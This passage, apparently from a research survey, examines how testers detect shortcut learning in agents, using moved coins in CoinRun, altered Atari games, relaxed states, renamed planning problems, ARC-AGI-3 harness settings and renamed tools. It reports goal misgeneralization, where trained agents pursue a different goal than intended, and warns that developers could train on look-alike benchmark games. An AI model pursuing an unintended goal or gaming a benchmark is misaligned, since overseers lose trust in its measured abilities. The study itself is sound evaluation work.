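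The model did almost as well with arbitrary symbols and written explanations as with meaningful names and explanations. It could still do the task with meaningful names alone, but less efficiently. With arbitrary symbols and no explanations, it had to try the commands and compare pictures from before and after. It succeeded in 1 of 20 trials and identified 23.3% of the commands correctly, compared with the 16.7% (one in six) expected from guessing.

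The model could evidently use unfamiliar symbols when it knew what they meant, so its failure in the hidden condition doesn't show that it depended on familiar names. It may have failed because it had trouble seeing small arm movements in the pictures. A tester who ran only the hidden condition could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had memorized the command names.

A disclosed relabelling is therefore a fairer test of whether a language-model agent relies on familiar names. If the agent succeeds with the original names but fails with new ones, and the documentation is equally clear for both, the names probably mattered. The agent may still have misread the documentation rather than acted from habit, and the tester can check this by asking it what each tool does before it starts.

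Replacing names doesn't necessarily hide what the actions do. A planning problem with meaningless names can still include a description of each action's effects, whereas the player of a game with unexplained controls has to discover what they do. Real software can be more like the game when its documentation is poor, and *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) finds that poor documentation lowers the performance of language-model agents.

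Some changes are only partly hidden. In *ScrambleToolBench*, calling a tool with the wrong arguments produces an error message that lists the expected ones, so an agent that guesses wrong on its first call can use that list for its second.

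## Moving the goal and making the game easier

New CoinRun levels can't show whether an agent has learned to go to the coin or only to go right, because the coin is always at the right-hand end. A tester can tell the two rules apart with a targeted edit, a change that makes them lead to different behaviour. The tester guesses which shortcut the agent is using, then either moves the goal away from where the shortcut leads or removes the feature it relies on. Sometimes the removal also makes the game easier, so added difficulty can't explain a lower score.

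### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first released in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided obstacles and crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

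Agents with a similar network had needed only a few thousand training levels to do almost as well on new levels as on old ones, so a shortage of levels can't be the reason.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, a term they took from Rohin Shah and colleagues. The agent's skills carry over to a new environment, but it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

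The test meets Irpan and Song's condition, because going to the coin is the best policy in both versions and the picture shows where the coin is. But going right also earned full reward in training, and was probably easier to learn.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test, and more randomization helped further. An agent that always ran right would now miss some rewards during training, so running right no longer earned as much as going for the coin.

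An agent that runs past the moved coin could be trying to go right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two goals with a second edit that let the agent pass through the end wall.

| Rule | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Coin moved, passable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Go to the end wall | Gets the coin | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall |
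| Go right | Gets the coin | Runs past the coin | Goes through the wall |

The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which fits "go right".

The same network also included a critic, which estimates future reward and which PPO uses during training to judge the agent's actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned a different shortcut from the part of the network that chose actions. A tester who looked only at the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

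### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it whenever it lies on the agent's route. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect the coin if the coin were invisible. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so seeing the coin apparently had some effect on them, though they usually ran past it.

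In a *CoinRun* replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Without a baseline, this raw score might mislead readers into thinking that the agent seeks the coin and often fails to reach it.

But a simple script that chose at random between three ways of moving right collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's advantage was 3.63 percentage points, or about 8% of the gap between the script's score and a perfect one. With so many test levels, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it got further and passed more coins. In one recorded level, it kept jumping against the right-hand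 wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

The two studies use different baselines. One is a script that ignores the coin and is also bad at avoiding obstacles, so a gap between it and the agent could come from either difference. The other is the same agent with the coin made invisible, which leaves its other skills unchanged, so a gap must come from its response to seeing the coin.

The 59.13% score is easier to interpret alongside that of an agent trained to seek the coin. Armstrong and colleagues' own method used a proprietary algorithm from a company where two of them worked. The algorithm examined unrewarded play on levels where the coin had been moved and proposed two possible goals, and a person picked the right one. After another 100,000 steps of training towards that goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins and would turn back for one it had passed. The extra training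 was short, so a coin-seeking agent might score higher, but the result suggests that 100% is the wrong score to compare 59.13% with.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels helped a great deal. One plausible reason is that going to the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, so it lost little by using the shortcut. In CoinRun, the randomly placed coin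 could be far from the end of the level.

In another maze, the goal in training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not learn to find it by location. The test maze contained a yellow gem, which matched the goal's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

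This result shows that the agent relied more on colour than on shape, but not that it made a mistake. Its training reward was equally consistent with "collect yellow things" and "collect lines", and only the designer could say which they intended. The test also used only one pair of objects, so a tester would need to repeat it with other colours and shapes before claiming a general preference for colour.

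In a third game, the agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the display that showed what it was carrying.

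### Changing Atari games through their memory

Researchers can move the coin in CoinRun by editing its public source code. The source code of Atari games is not available, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the contents of the console's memory while a game is running. Its first release had 50 variants of 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 220 variants of over 30 games.

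To make a variant, the researchers first find out which memory cells control which objects. In Pong, two cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing one of them moves the paddle, but changing the other has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

The researchers chose Pong because they suspected that an agent might place its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height roughly matches the ball's. Saliency maps can't show whether an agent uses this shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

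In the variant, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves normally again once the agent has hit it back. To hold the opponent still, the program keeps writing its previous vertical position back into memory while the ball is moving towards the agent. The ball obeys the same rules as before, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is going.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on this and other variants in 2025. Each agent had trained for 200 million frames on the original game with sticky actions. The table gives scores before and after the change for three of the learning methods, averaged over the middle half of the test episodes.

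| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stop and line up | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

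A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, with a maximum of 21. DQN and PPO went from winning easily to losing badly. IMPALA was a weaker player to begin with, but its score hardly changed, so agents can learn Pong without relying on that shortcut.

IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based methods, but its score still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 variants that people also played. Losses here are measured on the part of the score above random play, so a loss of 100% means that the agent did no better than pressing buttons at random.

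The object-centred agents had withstood colour changes, but most changes to the gameplay caused large drops in their performance. The best kind, which chooses actions with a decision tree, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 variants. Trouble reading the picture is therefore only part of the problem. An agent given the exact position of every ice block can still fail when the blocks stop moving.

### People as a control

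To check whether the variants were simply harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 games and one variant of each. They report 128 participants in one passage and 134 in another, with at least eight for each game. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes as a test, and then the variant for 15 minutes.

People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 variants, usually by a large amount. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents' scores fell much more.

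Blüml and colleagues describe all 15 variants as simplifications, but that is doubtful for these two. In the Bank Heist variant, police cars constantly chase the player and robberies earn more points, so whether it is easier depends on how well the player escapes. The Ms. Pac-Man variant only changes the maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants were tired, or that they had learned a safe route that didn't work in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, people had overfitted too.

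People also always played the variant last, which weakens the control. They had practised for only a few minutes before the first test, so they were probably still improving, and some of their gains may have come from extra practice. They could also learn the variant during their 15 minutes with it, while the agents had stopped learning. Half the participants could have played the variant first, or a separate group could have played the original twice. Practice is unlikely to explain all of the large gains, but it could hide a small increase in difficulty.

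### Relaxed states and avoidable failures

Software testers can use easier versions without relying on human players. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that a failure is not always the agent's fault. A self-driving car may be where no driver could avoid a crash. To call the crash a fault, the tester seems to need to know what the best possible driver would have done, which is usually too hard to compute.

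Their solution is to compare two states, $s$ and $t$, where $t$ is a relaxation of $s$. Roughly, this means that for any policy starting from $s$, some policy starting from $t$ does at least as well. For example, $s$ could be a busy road and $t$ the same road with one car removed. A driver who avoids a crash on the busy road can make the same moves on the emptier one and avoid a crash there too.

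Let $P(\pi, s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails when it starts from $s$, and let $P^*(s)$ be the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. Suppose the tester finds that $\pi$ fails more often on the easier state. Then

$$P(\pi, t) > P(\pi, s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t)$$

The tester measured the first step. The second holds because no policy can beat the best one, and the third because $t$ is a relaxation of $s$. So $\pi$ fails on $t$ more often than necessary. If it crashes 10% of the time on the busy road and 30% on the emptier one, at least 20 percentage points of the 30% are avoidable. The tester can find this fault without working out how well the best driver would do.

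This is a metamorphic relation, with the harder state as the source case and the easier one as the follow-up. It requires only that the agent do no worse when the task gets easier, whereas the mirrored corridor requires equal results.

Eniser and colleagues tested policies for three simulated tasks. To make the tasks easier, they removed a car from a two-lane road, lowered the ground beneath a landing spacecraft to give it more time, and smoothed the ground under a two-legged walker. A program collected a varied set of states. For each state where the policy did badly, the program tried up to 500 harder versions, looking for one where the policy did better.

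In the road task, they could also check the method by calculating the best possible result. The method found 553 faults in an average 24-hour run, compared with 589 for the exact calculation. Counting crashes would not work in the lander task, because at least half of the failures there were unavoidable. In the walking task, the policy averaged 302 points, about the most it could earn, but the method still found around 13 faults.

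The road figure is somewhat uncertain because Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure probability from 50 runs. With up to 500 comparisons for each state, a harder version could sometimes look better by chance, and they left proper statistical bounds to later work. They also ran the test with a fixed random seed, so that each comparison needed only one run from each state. On that test the method found 71 faults and the exact calculation found 80. A move that fails with one seed may still be the best on average, but in the lander task 98% of the faults from the fixed-seed test were also faults on average.

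A person had to design these relaxations. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2023) shows how to derive them automatically in classical planning, where a formal description lists every action and its effects. The method finds pairs of states in which every move available from the harder state has a match in the easier one.

Gimitest, the open-source tool from Gross and colleagues, lets testers run such checks on many simulators. It sits between the policy and the simulator and can change the environment before or after each step. In one demonstration, the researchers made pole-balancing easier by starting the pole closer to vertical. They found over 100 cases where the policy balanced the pole from the harder position but dropped it from the easier one.

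Starting the pole at a smaller angle may not always make it easier to balance. A leaning pole that is already swinging back towards vertical may be easier to balance than an upright one swinging at the same speed. The failures are probably still faults, because a good player can balance a pole that starts near vertical.

Testers can also correct the policy to check whether a failure was avoidable. The method in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* extracts simple rules from a trained policy, such as when to move north towards a pellet in Pac-Man. It then adapts the rules to other directions and makes the policy follow them. If the score rises, the policy had not learned to apply the rules in those directions. The higher score shows that a better result was possible, so the tester doesn't have to argue that one state is easier than another.

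### When removing danger removes points

The relaxation argument depends on what counts as success. In Eniser and colleagues' tasks, the agent fails if it crashes, and removing an obstacle can't make a crash harder to avoid. But in many Atari games, the dangerous objects are also a source of points, so removing them can also remove chances to score.

Kangaroo is the clearest example. According to the manual, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys gave agents 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the manual's goal. Removing the monkeys made it safer to reach the joey, but it also took away what the agents had learned to do for points. It may also have lowered the best possible score.

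The agents scored zero on this variant, which shows that they had not learned to reach the joey. This differs from the CoinRun failure because punching monkeys was the right strategy for the reward the agents received. The problem came at least partly from using the game's score to measure the intended goal.

Stopping the cars in Freeway is a cleaner relaxation. The player scores by getting a chicken across the road, and the cars give no points. IMPALA scored 35 with the cars stopped, compared with 33 in the original game, so a high score was possible. DQN scored 0 with the cars stopped. That score was avoidable, so it is a fault in Eniser and colleagues' sense.

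### Easier but unfamiliar

A failure of this kind still doesn't show that an agent had the wrong goal, because an easier game can look unlike anything the agent saw in training. DQN had never seen a stationary car in Freeway. It might have learned to wait for the car ahead to move on, which works in the original game but leaves it waiting forever in the variant. If so, the agent was trying to cross the road all along but failed to adapt.

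Another Freeway variant supports this objection. When the cars stood still at the edge of the road, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39, while IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11. With the cars stopped on the road, PPO had done badly and IMPALA well. Both variants allow high scores, so their difficulty can't explain why the two agents did well on opposite ones. How each network happens to respond to an unfamiliar scene seems to matter more.

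Eniser and colleagues limit this problem by adding or removing only one car at a time, so both states resemble ones the policy has encountered. They also warn that a policy may not generalize to a radically relaxed problem. Many of the HackAtari changes are much larger, such as stopping every car at once.

Another check is to train new agents on the variant. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO, using 10 million frames and three training runs for each condition. They also had a few people play each game after practising only the original. The table gives average scores.

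| Game and change | PPO, original only | PPO, original then variant | PPO, variant only | People, original | People, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
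| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The second column of scores is for agents that trained on the original game and played the variant without further training. In Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, agents that trained on the variant did about as well as agents normally do on the original. The same kind of network can therefore learn these variants, and the failures come from what the agents learned in the original game. They may have learned a shortcut or had only a narrow range of experience.

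Comparing only the changes in score also makes people look better at Pong than they were. Their scores barely changed when the opponent stood still, but they were losing badly in both versions. The PPO agent's score fell by almost 29 points, to about the same level as theirs.

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, people did far better on the variant, but PPO scored zero even after training on it. A random agent also scores zero there, so PPO probably never came across a reward to learn from. When Delfosse and colleagues also started the kangaroo on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, agents learned to reach it. These variants were easier for people to play but harder for agents to learn by trial and error. An agent trained on the original game may therefore fail on them because it never learned the necessary skill, not because it memorized a route.

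Blüml and colleagues conclude from the drops in score that the agents had learned misaligned policies, which choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. Most of their scores are not enough to support this conclusion. A low score on an easier game shows that an agent failed to carry over what it had learned, but the tester has to look at the agent's actions to show that it was pursuing another goal.

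Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent earn a low reward and that its behaviour be easier to explain as pursuit of some goal than as a fixed set of reactions. They compared the two explanations on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. Others wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route, then followed it. They calculated a probability of over 99.9% that the first kind was goal-directed, and about 7% that the second kind was.

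The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and it requires a list of possible goals, so testers usually have to judge from behaviour. The moved-coin agents' behaviour is good evidence of a different goal, since they avoided obstacles, reached the end of the level and carried on through the wall when they could. Confusion alone also doesn't easily explain the agent that tried to collect pictures of keys.

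A tester could check directly whether a Pong agent uses the suspected shortcut of placing its paddle by watching the opponent. If it does, its paddle should move to a height that depends on where the opponent has stopped, even when the ball is heading elsewhere. The tester could also make the opponent move in an unfamiliar way that still shows the ball's height, for example in short jerks. An agent that copes with the jerks but fails when the opponent stands still is probably using the opponent as a guide. If it fails at both, the unfamiliar movement may be enough to explain the failures.

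## Removing meaningful names from planning problems and games

A planning problem has all its rules written out in advance, so a tester can replace every name in it and still give the solver a complete description of what each action does. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), using two files. The domain file defines the available actions and the kinds of fact that can hold, such as a truck being in a city. The task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal.

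### One action under two sets of names

An action has preconditions, which must hold before the solver can use it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In a simple delivery domain, this action drives truck `?x` from city `?y` to city `?z`:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?x ?y ?z)
  :precondition (and (at ?x ?y) (road ?y ?z))
  :effect (and (at ?x ?z) (not (at ?x ?y))))
```

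The truck must be at `?y`, and a road must lead from there to `?z`. Afterwards the truck is at `?z` and no longer at `?y`. With random strings for names, the same action becomes:

```
(:action vqkt
  :parameters (?x ?y ?z)
  :precondition (and (ojwm ?x ?y) (zbex ?y ?z))
  :effect (and (ojwm ?x ?z) (not (ojwm ?x ?y))))
```

Words such as "precondition" and "not" are part of PDDL, so they stay. The tester replaces the other names, including those of objects, in the same way throughout both files. The step `(drive truck1 paris london)` might become `(vqkt hfru lnda csiy)`. Any valid plan for one version translates, step by step, into a valid plan for the other.

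The symmetry is therefore exact. A classical planner searches through combinations of facts and doesn't use the meaning of "truck", so renaming doesn't affect it. The change is also fully disclosed, so the $1/k$ limit on a blind first move doesn't apply.

### From Mystery Blocksworld to 360 new problems

The best-known renamed problem is Mystery Blocksworld. In ordinary Blocksworld, the solver rearranges blocks into given stacks, moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but uninformative names. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on disguised problems of this kind in 2023, and some models solved none. Several studies from that period concluded that language models could match patterns but not plan. The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, a widely used test set from 2023, were also small, with at most five blocks.

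*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems and added newer models in a 2026 revision. The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks. The models received both files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers then repeated the test with all action, fact and object names replaced by random strings.

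| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, had 30 minutes per problem on modest hardware. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it with the original names and nearly matched it with random ones, but used far more computation. GPT-4.1 failed completely after renaming, consistent with the earlier pattern, but it had solved few problems even with the original names.

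The losses for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 problems is less certain, because each model had only one attempt per problem and scores in individual domains rose as well as fell. After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more problems in Transport, a delivery domain, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner, which involves collecting tools and tightening nuts.

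On the renamed problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro also used substantially more reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model writes before it answers, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Some of the increase may have come from writing random strings, which usually take more tokens than common words. The number of solved problems doesn't show this increase, much as the final score didn't show the extra moves in the corridor with swapped actions.

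### Recognizing a disguised problem

A model may still recognize a problem after its names are replaced. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model often identified the domain from its structure alone. It consistently recognized Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, even though every name was a random string. It also consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile and Transport, but never the other four domains.

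Any test based on an exact symmetry has the weakness that renaming must preserve the problem's structure, and a model can recognize the problem from that structure. Matching two large environments may be hard in general, but it is probably easier for a domain file, which contains only a few short actions.

If recognition explained Gemini's high score, the model should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognize. The totals for the two groups of domains, each with 180 problems, don't show this:

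| Model | Domains Gemini recognized | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini lost seven problems in each group. It might have recognized any of the other four domains without writing that it had, but its reasoning gives no sign of this.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost a much larger share of the problems they had solved in the domains that Gemini recognized. They may have known useful strategies for these domains but failed to recall them without the familiar names. But these domains were also harder for both models under the original names, so more of the solved problems may have been near the limit of their ability. Corrêa and colleagues looked for recognition only in Gemini's reasoning, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

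### Lost memories and lost hints

A drop in performance after renaming may mean that the model relied on its memory of the many Blocksworld problems in its training data. On this explanation, words like "stack" and "block" helped it recall those problems, and without those words it had to plan from the rules and did worse.

The names may also have helped in a legitimate way. Someone who reads "truck" and "city" knows at once that a truck is in one city at a time and can usually drive back. Working this out from the preconditions and effects in the renamed file takes effort, and most people would find the renamed "drive" action harder to use. The renamed file still contains everything needed for a valid plan, so it satisfies Irpan and Song's condition. But a solver with limited time can do worse without the original names, even if it has never seen the domain before.

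Corrêa and colleagues used new problems, so memory of complete solutions is unlikely to explain the scores in either condition, but a model could still remember a strategy. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, a well-known method that works on any Blocksworld problem, including one with 477 blocks. A model that recalls this method has learned a general rule for Blocksworld, but not necessarily how to plan in an unfamiliar domain.

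The extra reasoning tokens fit the explanation that the model lost useful hints, since it had to work out what it could previously infer from the names. Gemini's small loss in the four domains it apparently didn't recognize also fits this explanation. The heavier losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in the other four domains fit the memory explanation somewhat better, but lost hints could also explain them.

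In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tried to separate a problem's structural difficulty from the difficulty of understanding its names. They measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, which renaming can't change. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems repeatedly, replacing more of the action and fact names each time.

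| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model always attempted a plan, so the decline came from more invalid plans, not from refusals. The fall from 67.5% to 40.0% means the model solved 11 fewer of the 40 problems, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures overlap slightly. The intervals don't account for both figures coming from the same problems, so the evidence for a real drop is probably stronger than the overlap suggests. The differences between neighbouring rows are too small to mean much.

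Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the names. Only the names changed, so the design broadly supports that conclusion. But it doesn't show whether the original names helped by cueing memorized material about Blocksworld or by making the rules easier to follow. Many of the additional failures were malformed actions or actions whose preconditions didn't hold. A model that confuses two random strings will make such errors even if it understands the problem well.

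In another of their experiments, the same model solved 30% of 40 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of 40 renamed ones (Mystery Blocksworld). They could not explain why it did better on the renamed problems, but the two sets were generated separately and may have differed in difficulty. A paired test, which uses the same problems under both sets of names, would rule out that explanation.

A tester could distinguish the two explanations by inventing a domain, giving it sensible names and then replacing them. No model could have memorized that domain, so a drop in performance would point to the loss of hints from the names. The tester could also describe Blocksworld in meaningful but unusual words, for example as a warehouse with crates. If performance recovered, the model had needed understandable names but not the familiar ones. The model might still recognize Blocksworld despite the new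 words, so the invented domain separates the explanations better.

### Games without names or rules

The ARC Prize Foundation's earlier reasoning tests for AI used grid puzzles in which numbers stood for colours. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number while reasoning about a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The foundation's researchers took this as strong evidence that the model had learned from such puzzles in training.

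For ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the foundation built 135 new turn-based games and kept 110 private. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Designers could not use letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The foundation also keeps the games' informal names secret, because a name could give away the goal.

The player gets no description of the rules, unlike the solver of a renamed planning problem. The system prompt reads, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest covers only how to submit an action and the fact that the model's reply will carry over to the next turn. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent also sees the current grid, its progress through the levels and the available inputs. It has to discover what the objects are, what the inputs do and what completes a level.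 Human testers received no instructions for the games either.

Some exploration is unavoidable, so the scoring compares models with people who were also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and an uncompleted level scores zero. Later levels count for more. A total of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the agent solved 70% of the games.

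When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, although it solved 231 of the 360 renamed planning problems, which suggests that meaningless symbols were not its main difficulty. But ARC-AGI-3 has no matching version with named objects and stated rules, so the low score doesn't show whether the model failed to discover the rules, identify the goal or plan its moves. The score also depended on how much the model could remember.

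### What the agent can remember

A model plays through a harness, the software that sends it each screen and passes its chosen action to the game. In July 2026, OpenAI examined the official ARC-AGI-3 harness after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for at most about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each.

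OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes old messages, instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the change gave the model no information about any game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind. He acknowledged that they might make comparisons between companies less fair, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

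The foundation now publishes results for two setups. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% in the adapter, far more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

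TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%, which it did with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives its Standard score as 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the Standard harness and 97.5% with its adapter.

GPT-6.2 Astra had to discover the rules in both setups, so an inability to discover them can't explain its 30-point gap. The Standard score also depends on how well a model chooses what to write down before the rest of its reasoning is discarded. That score is useful for comparing models under the same restriction. The adapter score is a better guide to what a model can learn with the memory it would normally have, but it measures the model and its provider's memory system together. Discarding the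 reasoning is a milder form of the handicap that memoryless agents have after a relabelling.

Comparing scores across the two setups exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large increase.

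The notes from GPT-6 Astra's games also show that the model made up its own names when it was given none. In one game it labelled parts of a mechanism by colour and wrote steps such as "extend8 to3". With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it wasn't succeeding by trying everything.

A harness can also contain human help with the games, which changes the meaning of a score much more. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 played a variant of one public game and scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around three other games. In another public game it scored 0.0% both ways. The high score shows that the model could read the grid and choose suitable actions, but the people who designed the harness deserve some of the credit. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games.

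Keeping games private doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. The foundation's researchers warn that a developer could generate many look-alike games to train on, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has done this. A model trained this way would still have to infer the rules of each private game, but it would already have been trained on similar kinds of rules.

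## Changing tools, apps and code for language-model agents

Researchers who train an agent themselves know every tool name and worked example it has seen, so they can change one familiar feature and measure the effect, as in the game experiments. These studies use small models. Tests of commercial agents cover stronger models and more realistic work, but outsiders rarely know what those models were trained on, so a drop in score is harder to trace to anything in their training.

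### Renamed tools after two kinds of training

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One takes a place's name and returns its coordinates, another takes coordinates and returns a phone number, and others give distances or ticket prices. The researchers replaced the real names and phone numbers with invented ones, so the agent had to use the tools. They wrote 6,050 questions for training and 880 for testing, each taking one to six tool calls.

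They then trained the same open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in two ways. One agent learned by imitating worked examples in which every call succeeded. The other learned by reinforcement learning, trying the questions itself and earning a reward that depended mostly on whether its answer was correct. With unchanged tools, the untrained model answered 29.3% of the test questions correctly, the imitation agent 82.3% and the reinforcement-learning agent 91.4%.

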